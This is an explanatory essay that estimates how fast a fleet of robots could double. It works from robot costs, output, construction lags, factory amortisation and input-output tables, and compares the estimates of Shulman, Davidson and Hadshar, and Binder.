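# How fast a robot fleet could double, estimated from robot prices and output

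## What a robot doubling time is and how it is calculated

A robot doubling time is the time it takes the number of working robots to double when robots and their factories make more robots. The idea comes from a debate about how advanced AI would affect the physical economy. Copying software takes moments, but building a robot takes metal, motors, batteries and electronics. People do most of that building today, and factories can't produce more people. If robots could do all the work, from mining ore to building factories and assembling the finished machines, each new robot would add to the workforce that makes the next one. The number of robots could then grow like savings at compound interest.

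To a first approximation, how fast a robot fleet can double depends on what a robot costs and how much value it produces in a year. The doubling time gives the pace of growth once robots can do the work, which present robots can't. Benjamin Todd, in 80,000 Hours' *How quickly could robots scale up?*, rates their dexterity as barely a toddler's, though improving rapidly. The doubling time can't be used to estimate when they will be good enough.

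### What copies itself, and what doubles

Robots can reproduce only together with the factories and equipment that supply them. A humanoid (a robot with a roughly human body) might one day assemble the joints of the next one, but the gears in those joints come from a gear factory, the steel from a mill and the electricity from a power station. The researcher Carl Shulman asked on the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2023 how long computers, robots, factories and supporting equipment, taken together, need to produce an equivalent quantity of the same things.

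The review *Fundamental Principles in Bacterial Physiology* (2017) models a bacterial cell as a set of molecular machines that copy themselves and make everything else in the cell, an idea that goes back to the mathematician John von Neumann. In steady growth, all the cell's components multiply at the same rate. A robot fleet would face much the same constraint. It could grow faster than the supply of gears or electricity for a while by taking what other industries now use, but not for many doublings.

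The fleet, meaning all robots in working order at a given moment, can double at a different rate from annual production, the number made in a year. In *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, the International Federation of Robotics, the industry's trade body, counted a fleet of 5 million industrial robots in 2025, up 9% in a year, and more than 600,000 new installations, up 11%. At those rates, the fleet would double in about eight years and annual installations in between six and seven. If installations instead stayed at 600,000 a year and no robot ever wore out, the fleet would still double in a little over eight years, but annual production would never double. The two doubling times match only after growth has held a constant rate for long enough.

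At the other extreme, Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report from the research group Epoch AI, estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025 and that annual production had been doubling every six months. They think this trend is probably anomalous, since it starts from almost nothing and most buyers want the machines for research or marketing. Six months is also not a robot doubling time in the sense used here, because human workers and outside money produced the growth and the humanoids themselves contributed almost nothing to it.

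The whole economy's doubling time can be much longer than the one calculated from a robot's cost and output. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, estimates in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) that a fully automated economy using American production methods could double its physical output roughly every year, compared with every few decades now. The same essay estimates that a single robot could pay for itself in six weeks. The economy would take longer to double because it also contains power stations, mines and buildings, which take far more capital to copy. A single doubling time for the economy is also imprecise during such a transition, because sectors grow at different rates. In Binder's more technical series, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, machinery and metals double within months while utilities lag well behind.

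### From payback to doubling

Write P for the production cost of one robot, V for the value of its output in a year, and M for its yearly upkeep. The payback time is how long the robot needs to produce value equal to its own cost:

payback time = P / (V − M)

P should be the cost of making the robot, which can differ from the price a buyer pays because the maker may sell at a profit or a loss.

If P is $100,000, about what Todd gives for a humanoid today, and V is $240,000 a year, the robot pays for itself in 100,000/240,000 of a year, or five months, ignoring upkeep. This value of V comes from 8,000 hours of work a year at $30 an hour. A year has 8,760 hours, so the calculation generously assumes that the robot is as good as a human worker and almost never idle.

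It would be natural to conclude that the fleet doubles every five months. That would be right if each robot's output piled up for five months and then turned into one new robot all at once. But a fleet doesn't have to wait. A hundred robots produce $2 million of value in a month, enough for 20 more. The next month there are 120 robots, and they produce enough for 24. The month after that, 144 robots yield nearly 29, and the fleet passes 200 during the fourth month. If new robots join the work continuously instead of at the end of each month, the fleet grows exponentially at a rate

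g = V / P = 2.4 per year

and the doubling time is

ln 2 / g = 0.693 / 2.4 = 0.29 years, or about 3.5 months.

With no delays and no wear, the doubling time is always about 69% of the payback time. Because growth compounds, a rate of 2.4 per year makes the fleet eleven times as large after a year, an increase of about 1,000% rather than 240%.

These calculations assume that all of the output goes into more robots. If the owners spend half of it on something else, g halves and the doubling time rises to about seven months. But *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that such high returns would attract a lot of outside capital, so the fleet could grow faster than its own earnings allow until the market is saturated. The self-financed rate would then be a soft lower bound on growth. That seems right for the early years, when robots are a small part of the economy and outside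 capital is plentiful. It applies much less to a fleet that already makes up most of industry, and investors can't buy robots faster than factories can make them.

### Upkeep and wear

Robots use electricity and computing power, and they break. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* allows $25,000 a year for these costs, including depreciation, and calls the figure conservative. Subtracting it from the example robot's output lengthens the payback time to a little over five and a half months and the doubling time to just under four months.

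It is cleaner to separate running costs from robots that drop out of the fleet. If robots last L years on average, and a constant fraction 1/L of them fails each year, then

g = (V − M) / P − 1 / L

In the US data in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, industrial equipment typically loses 10 to 20% of its value a year, which corresponds to an L of five to ten years. Wear at this rate makes little difference for a robot this productive. If L is five years and we ignore upkeep, g falls from 2.4 to 2.2 and the doubling time rises from 3.5 months to 3.8.

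For a mediocre robot, wear can determine whether the fleet grows at all. Suppose the same $100,000 machine has a net output of $30,000 a year. Without wear, g is 0.3 and the fleet doubles in 2.3 years. With a five-year life, g is 0.1 and doubling takes almost seven years. With a three-year life, the fleet shrinks because the average robot fails before its output has covered the price of its replacement. A fleet can sustain itself only if L is longer than the payback time. If L is only slightly longer, the fleet doubles very slowly, however cheap the robot looks.

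The constant failure rate is a somewhat pessimistic simplification. If every robot ran for exactly five years and then stopped, the mediocre fleet would double in about four years instead of seven, because most machines in a growing fleet are young. Overstating how long robots last would make the estimate too optimistic. Binder notes that equipment with moving parts wears out roughly in proportion to use, so a robot assumed to work 8,000 hours a year should not also be assumed to last as many years as one that runs a single shift.

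### The construction lag

So far, value has turned into working robots instantly. In practice there is a construction lag, a delay between spending resources on a factory or machine and getting output from it. Call the lag t, measured in years, and write q for V/P, leaving out upkeep and wear again. The robots entering service today are the ones that the fleet paid for t years ago, when it was smaller by a factor of exp(−g·t). The growth rate therefore has to satisfy

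g = q · exp(−g · t)

The unknown g is on both sides of the equation, so one solves it by trial or with a standard function called the Lambert W. For q = 2.4 and a lag of six months, g is about 1.27 per year, since 2.4 × exp(−0.635) ≈ 1.27. The doubling time is then about 6.5 months, nearly twice what it was without the lag. It is now also longer than the payback time, which is still five months when measured from the day the robot starts work. The bacterial review makes the same general point about cells, that growth is still exponential when copying involves a real delay, but simple division no longer gives the doubling time from the copying time.

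The table gives the doubling time in months for the example robot, for one that produces twice as much per dollar of cost, and for one that produces ten times as much. The last case is the example robot at a cost of $10,000, and Todd thinks the cost could fall that far if production increased a thousandfold.

| Construction lag | q = 2.4 (payback 5 months) | q = 4.8 (payback 2.5 months) | q = 24 (payback half a month) |
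|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5 | 1.7 | 0.3 |
| 3 months | 5.2 | 3.3 | 1.5 |
| 6 months | 6.5 | 4.4 | 2.2 |
| 1 year | 8.9 | 6.4 | 3.6 |
| 2 years | 12.8 | 9.7 | 5.9 |

Without a lag, making robots ten times better cuts the doubling time to a tenth. With a two-year lag, it cuts the doubling time only from 12.8 months to 5.9, because better robots let the fleet start more projects but each project takes as long as before. Ten times as many projects is about 3.3 extra doublings (2 to the power 3.3 is roughly ten), and the fleet gets them only after the full lag. The actual gain is smaller still, because the same two-year wait sets back a faster-growing economy more. When lags are this long, shortening them helps more than improving the robots. Starting from the two-year row, halving the lag reduces the doubling time to 8.9 months, while doubling the robot's output reduces it only to 9.7.

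Denain and Rivière estimate that a new factory takes six to nine months to build in China when construction is fast, and two years or more in most Western countries. The lag t in the formula should be shorter than the construction time. Binder points out that builders commit materials and equipment gradually, so the average dollar is tied up for only about half that time. That makes t three to five months in the fast Chinese case and a year or more in the Western one. The example robot's doubling time would then be five to nine months, or longer where building is slow. This estimate is crude because it uses a single t in place of an average over many different delays. The construction delay applies only to the factory, which produces robots continuously once it is finished.

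### What the simple division leaves out

When we divide cost by output, we assume that a dollar of robot work can always be turned into a dollar's worth of new robot. There are several reasons to doubt this.

The cost of a robot today includes only a small share of the cost of the factory that made it, because accountants spread the factory's cost over many years of production (amortisation). A fleet that doubles within a year has to pay for a second factory almost at once. The $240,000 also buys 2.4 robots only if steel, motors, precision gears and electricity remain available at today's prices. Robots could work in the mines and mills too, but those need their own equipment, some of which is slow to build.

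The value of a robot's work would also change. A robot that cleans houses for $30 an hour earns its owner the price of a second robot in five months, but its work does not help build one. The owner can buy the second robot only if someone else's factories can supply it. Once robots do most of the work in the economy, only the hours spent making robots, their factories and their inputs expand the fleet, and it is unclear whether a human wage fairly measures the value of such an hour. The cost of a robot would fall at the same time, since much of it is ultimately wages. Shulman says the financial and physical returns will diverge, and uses the payback time in dollars only as a first step towards the physical replication time. Binder avoids the problem by tracking physical output without converting it into GDP.

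The published estimates differ largely in how many of these omitted factors they try to include. Shulman starts from a payback time of "some months" and, after allowing for factories, still expects robots to double in less than a year. Binder calculates about a year from the capital needs of a whole automated economy, and cites a 2025 estimate by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar as consistent with that. Todd, and Denain and Rivière, consider the earlier stage, when people still do most of the work of making robots.

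## The payback estimates of Shulman and of Davidson and Hadshar

Carl Shulman estimated the robot doubling time, starting from wages, in a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*. A factory worker can earn $50,000 a year, and Shulman suggested that an excellent one who worked all the time might produce a few hundred thousand dollars of value. A $50,000 robot that could do this worker's job would pay for itself in three months if it produced $200,000 a year, or in two months at $300,000 a year.

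No existing robot can do that. Shulman based the $50,000 on the price of the better industrial robots and assumed that advanced AI would supply the control software they lack. He acknowledged that robots also need hands, which are expensive. He attributed the expense partly to small production runs, since manufacturers have little reason to make many hands until software can use them well.

Shulman did the same calculation for the chips that run AI. A chip that costs tens of thousands of dollars and does work worth $100 an hour pays for itself in a few weeks. It could cost ten times as much and still pay for itself well within a year. On his numbers, a robot's cost can rise only four- to sixfold before the payback time reaches a year, and he next made a correction that could raise some costs by more than that.

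### Paying for a factory in one year

The correction concerns amortisation. The cost of a year's robot production normally includes only a tenth of the cost of a factory that will run for ten years. If everything has to double in one year, that year's production has to cover the whole cost of a second factory, because what the factory makes in the following nine years comes too late to help. A single company can borrow against that later output, but the economy as a whole can't, because it needs the steel and labour now.

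Shulman concluded that capital costs could go up as much as tenfold for things like large buildings. The cost of equipment that companies now write off over five years would go up about fivefold.

He expected savings to offset this. Wages would drop out of the cost of a robot once AI did the thinking and robots did the manual work. Making far more robots would also lower the cost of each one. In 2023 robot makers produced hundreds of thousands of industrial robots, while the car industry produced over 60 million cars. AI would improve the designs and supervise each step of production more closely than any factory manager can today. Shulman thought these changes could cut costs tenfold or more, so that the $50,000 robot might cost $5,000 at today's capital costs. If capital costs then rose tenfold, the robot would cost at most about $50,000, and it would still produce hundreds of thousands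 of dollars of value a year. He therefore expected the number of robots to double in less than a year at first, and later in months.

Shulman's tenfold saving is a guess, because he described where it would come from but didn't add up the parts. However, he considered only familiar kinds of robots and cost reductions like those other industries have achieved, and he set aside the much faster reproduction of bacteria and insects. His conclusion also needs less than a tenfold saving, because faster doubling raises only the factory's part of a robot's cost and doesn't change how much copper the robot needs.

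He returned to the estimate a year later in 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*. This time the industrial robots cost $50,000 to $100,000, and each replaced several workers. If "several" means three workers at $50,000 a year, the payback time is four to eight months before any corrections. Shulman expected the payback time to be well under a year once the industry had grown by several orders of magnitude and the technology had improved correspondingly. His estimate is therefore for a mature robot industry, and the first doublings could be slower.

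He also gave a real example of the factory problem: TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips. In 2022 it had revenue of about $70 billion and owned plant and equipment worth about $100 billion. To pay for a second set of factories out of one year's sales, it would have needed roughly $170 billion in revenue, so its prices would have had to be about 2.4 times as high. That is a large increase but far less than tenfold, even in an industry known for its expensive factories.

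### A five-month payback and its corrections

Davidson and Hadshar set out the calculation step by step in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025). They published the paper through the research organisation Forethought as a "rough research note" and warned that they were less confident than usual in its methods and conclusions.

They imagine that humanoid robots drop from the sky tomorrow. The robots can do every physical task as well as a person and cost the same as today's humanoids. AI systems direct them as well as the most productive human workers direct themselves. The robots then multiply without any human help. A manual worker in the United States earns about $40,000 a year. The robots work day and night, which triples their output, and they are twice as productive as the average worker:

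$40,000 × 3 × 2 = $240,000 a year

At $100,000 each, they pay for themselves in five months, the same as the example robot in the previous section.

The cost is the less certain of the two figures. Davidson and Hadshar chose $100,000 as a round number from Goldman Sachs's range of $30,000 to $150,000. A $30,000 robot would pay for itself in six weeks, and a $150,000 robot in seven and a half months.

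The doubling for productivity also depends on which studies one believes. In the study they cite to support it, a worker one standard deviation above the norm produces twice as much as the median worker. Elsewhere in the same note, they cite two studies of mostly manual jobs in which even a worker three standard deviations above average produces only 1.6 to 1.9 times the average. By those studies, a factor of two is slightly more than the best human workers achieve. Whether real robots could come close to either multiplier is a separate question.

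Davidson and Hadshar call the five-month figure too simplistic and make two corrections that lengthen it. One makes Shulman's point about factories more exact. They multiply the factory's cost by the number of years over which companies now spread it, divided by the robot doubling time in years. If companies now spread the cost over ten years, it rises tenfold with a one-year doubling time and fivefold with a two-year doubling time.

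The other correction accounts for how quickly factories would have to be built. A new factory takes one to two years to build, and they say a five-month doubling time would require building factories in weeks, about 50 times faster. They expect this to be extremely expensive and perhaps impossible without better technology.

A 50-fold speed-up seems far too high, since one to two years is only about two and a half to five times as long as five months. The fleet also doesn't have to finish a factory within a single doubling, as long as it starts enough factories early. Building a complex factory in a few months does seem likely to cost more than building it in two years, though nobody knows how much more.

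Both corrections matter less when growth is slower, and Davidson and Hadshar judge that they stop mattering at a doubling time of around two years. They therefore raise their estimate from five months to between one and two years. They then lower it to about a year or less, because they say the doubling time would halve if human thinking accounts for half the cost of building a robot today and AI makes that thinking nearly free.

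### Solving the amortisation rule

The rule for factories is circular, because the doubling time depends on what a robot costs and the cost of the factory depends on the doubling time. Davidson and Hadshar check that two years looks workable rather than solving for the doubling time. They reason that a robot would produce six times as much in two years as in five months, while its factory costs would be only five times as high. The output multiple should be 4.8 (24 months divided by 5), so on their own comparison two years is very slightly too short.

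The comparison is also too pessimistic, because it treats the whole cost of the robot as if it were factory cost. Suppose instead that a share s of the robot's cost is amortised factory and the rest is materials, parts and labour. With P for the cost of the robot, V for the value of its yearly output, and T for the doubling time in years, the rule becomes

T = (P/V) · ((1 − s) + s · 10/T)

Take s = 10%. The $100,000 robot then includes $10,000 of factory cost and $90,000 of everything else. If we guess that T is five months, the factory cost goes up 24-fold to $240,000, and the total comes to $330,000. At $240,000 a year, the robot needs 16.5 months to produce that much, so five months was too short. If we guess 16.5 months, the factory cost goes up only about sevenfold, the total falls to $163,000, and the robot needs just eight months. The guess and the answer agree at about 10 months,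 when the robot costs $206,000 in effect. One can get there directly by multiplying both sides by T and solving the quadratic:

T² − (P/V)(1 − s) · T − 10s · (P/V) = 0

The table gives T in months for the same robot, first at today's costs and then with all costs halved, including the cost of the factory.

| Factory share of the robot's cost | T at today's costs | T with all costs halved |
|---|---|---|
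| 0% | 5.0 | 2.5 |
| 10% | 10.3 | 6.7 |
| 30% | 15.3 | 10.4 |
| 50% | 18.6 | 12.9 |
| 100% | 24.5 | 17.3 |

If the factory accounts for only a tenth of the robot's cost, T rises from five months to ten. T rises more slowly at higher factory shares, because slower growth gives each factory more time to pay for itself. It reaches one year at a factory share of about 16% and two years at about 95%. The range of one to two years therefore covers most possible factory shares, and the upper end is very unlikely.

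Cheaper labour also reduces T by less than Davidson and Hadshar suggest. Halving every cost cuts T by about a third instead of a half, because a fleet that doubles faster has to pay for its factories sooner. T falls by even less if the saving applies to making robots but not to building factories. With a 10% factory share, taking $50,000 of labour out of the robot's other costs reduces T only from 10.3 months to 8.8.

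On Shulman's own inputs, the equation also gives a doubling time of less than a year, as he claims, even without his tenfold saving, unless the factory share is above roughly 55%. For a $50,000 robot that produces $300,000 a year, T without the saving is about six months if the factory share is 10% and nine months if it is 30%. With the saving, T would be about seven weeks at a 10% share and twelve weeks at 30%. Delays in building factories would then matter more than cost.

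Treating T as the doubling time is a simplification. If new robots start work continuously, the same equation holds with 1/T as the growth rate, and the fleet doubles in 69% of T. At today's costs, that is seven months for a 10% factory share and between ten and eleven for 30%. Construction lags lengthen these times. With a four-month lag on all spending, which is about right for fast construction in China, they become nine and twelve months. With a one-year lag, they become eleven and a half and fifteen. So if we assume that a robot costs $100,000 and produces $240,000 a year, about a year is a reasonable estimate of the doubling time, and it doesn't depend much on the accounting details.

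Shulman gets a shorter time than Davidson and Hadshar mainly because he assumes cheaper robots and better technology. They hold physical technology at today's level and add only abundant AI thinking, while he counts on the improvements that would come with a much larger industry. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he said that one could argue for a doubling time of one year, or perhaps two or four, if manufacturing, robotics and solar power were already close to their limits. He thought that assumption would be hard to defend after decades of steady progress. But the longer doubling times may describe the first few doublings fairly well, before the improvements arrive.

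### The check against US manufacturing

Davidson and Hadshar trust the payback calculation less than a second method, which estimates how quickly today's factories and machines could produce their own value. In 2022, US manufacturers used $5.4 trillion of physical capital to produce $2.6 trillion of value added, which is the value of their output minus what they paid for materials and other inputs. If all that value added could become new physical capital, the stock would double in about two years (5.4/2.6). They note that this ignores the time it takes to build factories, but they consider the effect small because companies have built very ambitious ones in under a year. It also ignores labour, which is very roughly half of the cost, but they expect running the factories day and night to more than make up for that. They think superhuman AI managers could make the factories two to four times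 as productive, which would bring the doubling time down to a year or less. They credit the idea for this method to Constantin Arnscheidt and Damon Binder. Binder's own estimate of about a year comes from a more detailed version, which, according to Forethought's *How fast is post AGI growth*, uses tables of what each industry buys from the others.

The manufacturing data also provide a rough estimate of the factory share. Spread over ten years, $5.4 trillion of capital costs $0.54 trillion a year, or 21% of value added. The same calculation for TSMC gives about 14% of revenue. With a share of 21%, the $100,000 robot has a T of 13 months at today's costs and nine months if all costs are halved. The true share could be higher, because both figures exclude the mines and power stations that supply the factories, and TSMC's also excludes its suppliers' factories.

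Both methods arrive at about a year, but their agreement is limited evidence because they share some of their most uncertain assumptions. Both assume that machines run around the clock and that AI gets much more out of each hour. Without the productivity gain, the manufacturing method gives two years. In the payback method, a robot that is only as productive as an average worker produces $120,000 a year, and T at a 21% factory share rises from 13 months to about 20. The two- to fourfold gain from AI management is a judgement. Davidson and Hadshar multiplied their estimates for better workers and better-run firms to get a sixfold gain, then lowered it because new factories are hard to build quickly.

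### Slips in the note, and which conclusion to use

Davidson and Hadshar make a few errors in presenting their figures. Their summary table inverts both ratios, giving the doubling time as value added divided by capital, and as the worker's wage divided by the cost of the robot. Taken literally, these formulas would make the doubling time about six months by the manufacturing method and 2.4 years by the payback method, and more productive robots would take longer to double. The text has both ratios the right way round. Davidson and Hadshar also give the manufacturing figures as $2.6 billion and $5.4 billion, but both should be in trillions. The ratio is the same either way, so the two-year result stands.

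Their inconsistent conclusions are a more serious problem. In the main text they put the initial doubling time "on the order of a year", and both methods in the appendix give about a year or less. Yet they end that discussion with "a few years". Just before that, they list reasons to expect the real doubling time to be towards the short end of their range. People would help to build the robots, and existing factories could switch to making them before the fleet needed new ones. They add that solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have each doubled about every two years. That shows manufacturers can expand production of complex products quickly, but two years is longer than the estimate it is meant to support.

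One year is the better figure to take from the note, because the calculations lead to it and Davidson and Hadshar start from it when they extrapolate to much faster doublings, eventually in days. For comparison, they report that the world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double, with people doing the work. Davidson also discusses the case for weekly doubling times with the philosopher Will MacAskill in Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?* (2026).

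Human help could matter a great deal at the start. Shulman expects a first phase in which AI directs human workers through phones and headsets while converted car factories produce robots. Davidson and Hadshar guess that this kind of direction could raise physical output about tenfold. They assume that workers become twice as productive, firms become three times as productive, and twice as many people do manual work. This one-time gain would give the robots a larger industrial base to start from, but it wouldn't change how fast they double once human labour is a small part of the total.

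*The industrial explosion* (2025), by Davidson and Hadshar, also assumes that robots reinvest everything they produce, which one of the authors made clear only in reply to a reader of the forum post. Today's economy reinvests about 20% of its output and consumes the rest. The author said that doublings would take five times as long if this continued. With the amortisation rule, the slowdown is closer to threefold, because slower growth also makes the factories cheaper. T would be about 2.7 years with a 10% factory share and 3.3 years with 30%. This changes T more than any plausible error in the factory share would. Very high returns would probably push reinvestment well above 20%, but it wouldn't reach 100% in an economy where people also want houses, food and holidays.

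### Raw materials, mines and energy

A reader who had downvoted *The industrial explosion* made the sharpest objection in its comments. The reader argued that robot factories need energy and raw materials to make more factories, and that prices would rise sharply as soon as demand did. Cheap robot labour would also make land and capital relatively scarcer, which would limit growth whatever the theoretical doubling time. The reader added that cheap labour is not new, since labour was abundant and land and capital were scarce in Europe for most of the past thousand years.

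The authors agreed that raw materials deserved more investigation, but replied that their estimate already partly included them. The manufacturing method estimates how long a dollar of physical capital takes to create a dollar of value, and some of that value can come from mining. Prices would rise as the best deposits ran out, but people have previously found new deposits and learned to do without scarce materials. The authors asked why this should work less well in future.

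This reply is only partly convincing. Their calculation uses the capital and output of manufacturing, which buys its ore and fuel from other industries, so it omits the capital used in mining. Past prices also come from an economy that took decades to double, so they are a poor guide to what copper would cost if demand doubled every year.

The reader answered that exploring a deposit and showing that it is worth mining normally takes over a decade, planning and permits another 1.8 years, and construction and setting up production 2.6 years. Davidson and Hadshar asked how much of this was bureaucracy, which their analysis assumes away, and how much faster robots could do the work day and night with ten times the money. They added that a three-year construction time doesn't limit the fleet to doubling every three years. Robots could double every year if builders planned each new generation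 of mines for eight times the capacity. This would take a larger share of the robots' labour, but they thought it manageable because mines cost much less than the rest of manufacturing capital.

The arithmetic supports them if the deposits are already known. Permits and construction together take 4.4 years, and a fleet that doubles every year grows 21-fold in that time. Paying for mines 4.4 years ahead is therefore 21 times the burden of paying on delivery. If builders spend the money gradually, so that the average dollar waits half as long, the burden is four to five times as heavy. Total costs would then rise by around 4% if mines accounted for 1% of the cost of expanding the fleet, and by more than a third if they accounted for 10%.

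Exploration is much harder to fit into such rapid growth. The whole process, including exploration, takes over 14 years, in which time a fleet that doubled annually would grow more than 16,000-fold. Nobody could usefully plan mines for a fleet that size. Rapid growth would have to rely on known deposits, including those too poor to mine at today's prices, or on much faster exploration. Existing mines could supply a small fleet for its first few doublings, so it would need new robot factories before it needed new mines.

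Another reader questioned the authors' claim that resource shortages had never capped economic growth. This reader noted that for most of history people lived close to the limit of what the land could support, and that the population would probably have grown much faster with unlimited good land. The authors answered that society has spent only a minority of its income on raw materials for the past few hundred years, which suggests they weren't a severe bottleneck. The reader also argued that because the economy has grown by four or five orders of magnitude over the past 10,000 years, it would be surprising if resources stopped the next tenfold increase. It would be less surprising if they stopped growth somewhere in the next thousandfold, though the reader still put the chance below 50%. A thousandfold increase is about ten doublings, so the historical record is stronger evidence that resources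 won't stop the first few doublings than that they won't stop the later ones.

Energy raises a similar problem. A solar panel's energy payback time is how long it must run to produce as much energy as went into making it. One reader cited a review that puts this at one to four years, depending on the type of panel, and a study that puts it at about half a year for a wind turbine in Brazil. The reader argued that a solar-powered factory could never copy itself faster than its panels could produce the energy used to make them, and that storage for nights and cloudy weeks would stretch the time to years. Others replied that this is a limit of present technology. Duckweed, a small water plant, runs on sunlight and doubles in days.

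Shulman had given more favourable figures to 80,000 Hours. He said the leading solar cells generate as much energy as was used to make them in under a year, and in about two-thirds of a year at the best desert sites. He recognised that the amortisation problem applies to energy, because these figures spread the energy used to build a solar factory over all the panels it will ever make, while a fast-growing industry would have to supply that energy up front. He still expected a further tenfold improvement or so, like the gains since the 1950s, to bring the doubling time for energy down to about a month.

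That month applies to a later stage, as does much of Shulman's optimism about robots. With present panels, an economy that ran entirely on solar power would struggle to double in a year, even if its robots could pay for themselves in five months. The first robots wouldn't face this limit, because they could use existing power stations. The limit would begin to matter once the fleet used a substantial part of the world's electricity.

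## Binder's estimate: robots that pay back in six weeks, an economy that doubles in a year

Damon Binder's estimate includes the mines and power stations that the payback calculations leave out. His 2026 series, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, uses US government statistics on what every industry buys and owns to estimate how fast a fully automated economy could grow. The numbers below come from the version of 9 May 2026, in which he revised the robot and computing figures and so lowered the growth rates moderately. Robots are a small part of the economy he models, so their cost affects his estimate much less than it affects Shulman's or Davidson and Hadshar's.

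### Six weeks for the robot

Binder's robot costs $30,000 to make and works in place of people who cost $30 an hour:

$30 × 8,760 hours ≈ $260,000 a year

The robot pays for itself in six weeks. Binder calls the $260,000 figure conservative because employers also pay for benefits, breaks, management and safety. But the assumed hours are optimistic, because they leave the robot no time for repairs.

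The $30,000 figure is a projection. Binder estimates that today's humanoids cost in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars, but they contain much the same parts as a car, and he thinks a cost below $100,000 is plausible with mass production. At $100,000, the payback time would be about 20 weeks. In his essay from later that year, he expects the cost to be tens of thousands of dollars at the car industry's production volumes.

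If the economy only had to copy robots, a six-week payback would let the fleet double in about four weeks. But a robot in a steel mill produces nothing without the mill, and mills, machine tools and power stations take longer to reproduce. In Binder's estimate, even if robots and computing were free, the economy would take 1.1 years to double with plants running as they do now. Cheaper robots can't reduce the doubling time below that unless something else about production changes.

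### How the input-output calculation works

An input-output table records what each industry buys from every other industry. For example, it might show how many dollars of steel go into a dollar's worth of cars. Binder uses the US tables for 2017, which he divides into 398 industries. He adds data on the equipment and buildings each industry owns and how fast they wear out. He also includes public roads, water systems and power plants, which raise total capital from about $27 trillion to $34 trillion.

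For an economy with one industry, the calculation would be short. Suppose that a dollar of yearly output uses up 50 cents of materials and energy and wears out 5 cents' worth of equipment, and that producing it takes 75 cents' worth of equipment and buildings. That leaves 45 cents for expansion, so the industry can grow at

g = (1 − 0.50 − 0.05) / 0.75 = 0.6 per year

and it doubles in about 14 months. These numbers are invented, but the answer is close to Binder's.

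With 398 industries, each of the fractions becomes a table:

(I − A − D) · x = g · B · x

Here x lists the industries' outputs, and I · x equals x. A contains the inputs that production uses up, D the replacements for worn-out capital, and B the capital that each industry needs. The left side is what remains of each product after the economy has run and maintained itself for a year. The right side is what the economy needs to grow at the rate g. Only one mix of industries lets them all grow at the same rate with nothing left over. The g for this mix is the maximum growth rate, also called the von Neumann growth rate.

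In this mix, construction rises from 4.7% of output today to 19.5%, and machinery from 1.1% to 17.1%. Consumer goods and most services almost disappear.

The equation so far leaves out labour. Binder adds it by giving each industry the robots and computing that would replace its workers, in proportion to its current spending on them. He assumes that a robot working around the clock replaces about four full-time employees, who cost $70,000 a year each. A $30,000 robot therefore does $280,000 worth of work a year, and an industry needs roughly 10 cents' worth of robots for each dollar of its current annual spending on physical labour. It also needs about 5 cents' worth of data centre for each dollar of annual spending on all labour, including physical labour, because the AI that controls the robots also runs in data centres.

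A steelmaker that spends $100 million a year on labour, 80% of it physical, would need about $8 million worth of robots and would rent computing from a data centre worth $5 million. Binder also has to model the industry that makes the robots. He has no data on a large humanoid robot industry, so he approximates its purchases with a blend of machinery, electronics, vehicles and electrical equipment, and assumes that its factories resemble car factories.

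The computing figure is much less certain than the robot figure. Binder relies on a 2020 estimate by the researcher Joe Carlsmith that 10^15 operations per second are plausibly enough to match a human brain. On that basis, a server with eight AI chips could replace about 130 workers. The server costs $425,000, including its share of the building, cooling and power supply. Binder says it would pay for itself in about a week, but his figures give about two and a half weeks. This error doesn't affect the growth rates, because the model uses the 5 cents directly.

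### What happens if robots cost ten times as much

*The AI Industrial Explosion* gives growth rates for free labour, for a $30,000 robot with Carlsmith's central computing estimate, and for a case in which robots and computing both cost ten times as much. The table shows the doubling times in years.

| How much plants run | Free labour | $30,000 robot | Tenfold robot and computing costs |
|---|---|---|---|
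| As now | 1.1 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| At full capacity on existing shifts | 0.90 | 0.97 | 1.7 |
| Around the clock, with normal downtime | 0.81 | 0.88 | 1.5 |
| Every hour of every week | 0.50 | 0.55 | 1.0 |

Binder expects an automated economy to fall between the last two rows. Robots could maintain machines and change tools faster than people do, but equipment would still need to cool and cutting tools would still wear out.

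A tenfold increase in cost less than doubles the doubling time, which rises from 1.2 to 2.1 years at current plant use. In the simple payback formula, the same increase would multiply the doubling time by ten. The effect is smaller here because robot making accounts for only about 1.4% of output in the fastest-growing economy, and data centres for another 0.5%.

These percentages slightly understate the importance of robots. Robots and computing add about five weeks to the doubling time at current plant use, or 8% of the total, so making them ten times as expensive would raise their contribution to nearly a year. If they accounted for only 2% of the doubling time, the same price increase would lengthen it by less than a fifth. The difference probably arises partly because total output includes all the steel, parts and fuel that industries sell to each other and use up. Robots are capital,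 so they take a larger share of investment than of output.

The doubling time rises almost linearly with cost, so we can estimate cases that Binder doesn't report. If a robot cost $100,000 and computing costs rose in proportion, the economy would double in about a year and a half at current plant use, or in a little over a year with plants running around the clock.

The tenfold case can also represent a robot that costs $30,000 but does a tenth of the work Binder assumes. That reading only works if ten bad robots can do the job of one good one. In the model, an industry with poor robots buys more of them, and its other machines keep running at full pace. A clumsy robot that held up a machine tool would also waste the capacity of the machine tool, which could cost much more than the robot.

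A factor of ten is a fairly mild test for computing, because Carlsmith's plausible range spans four orders of magnitude. In reply to a reader, Binder acknowledged that growth could slow greatly if computing cost a thousand times more, but he doubted the slowdown would last because the cost of running AI keeps falling.

The estimate assumes that robots and AI can do the work. A reader who reposted Forethought's interview with Binder objected that his analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but give very little indication of how likely it is. That seems true of the growth model. Binder partly addresses the objection in the fifth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, where he breaks the jobs this economy would need into tasks. More than half of the work would either disappear or, like paperwork and coordination, need no body. Operating vehicles and other machines accounts for 6%,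 and inspecting things or reading instruments for 8%.

The remaining 33% needs movement and manual dexterity. About half of this manual work is in factories, 32% is outdoors, and 18% is maintenance and repair, which Binder considers particularly hard to automate. The growth model assigns robot bodies to industries in proportion to all their production workers, so it may include more robots than the economy needs. However, robots would have to improve most to do this manual work.

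### Delays, materials and consumption

Binder adds the other obstacles one at a time. The table converts his growth rates into doubling times in months, and each row includes everything above it.

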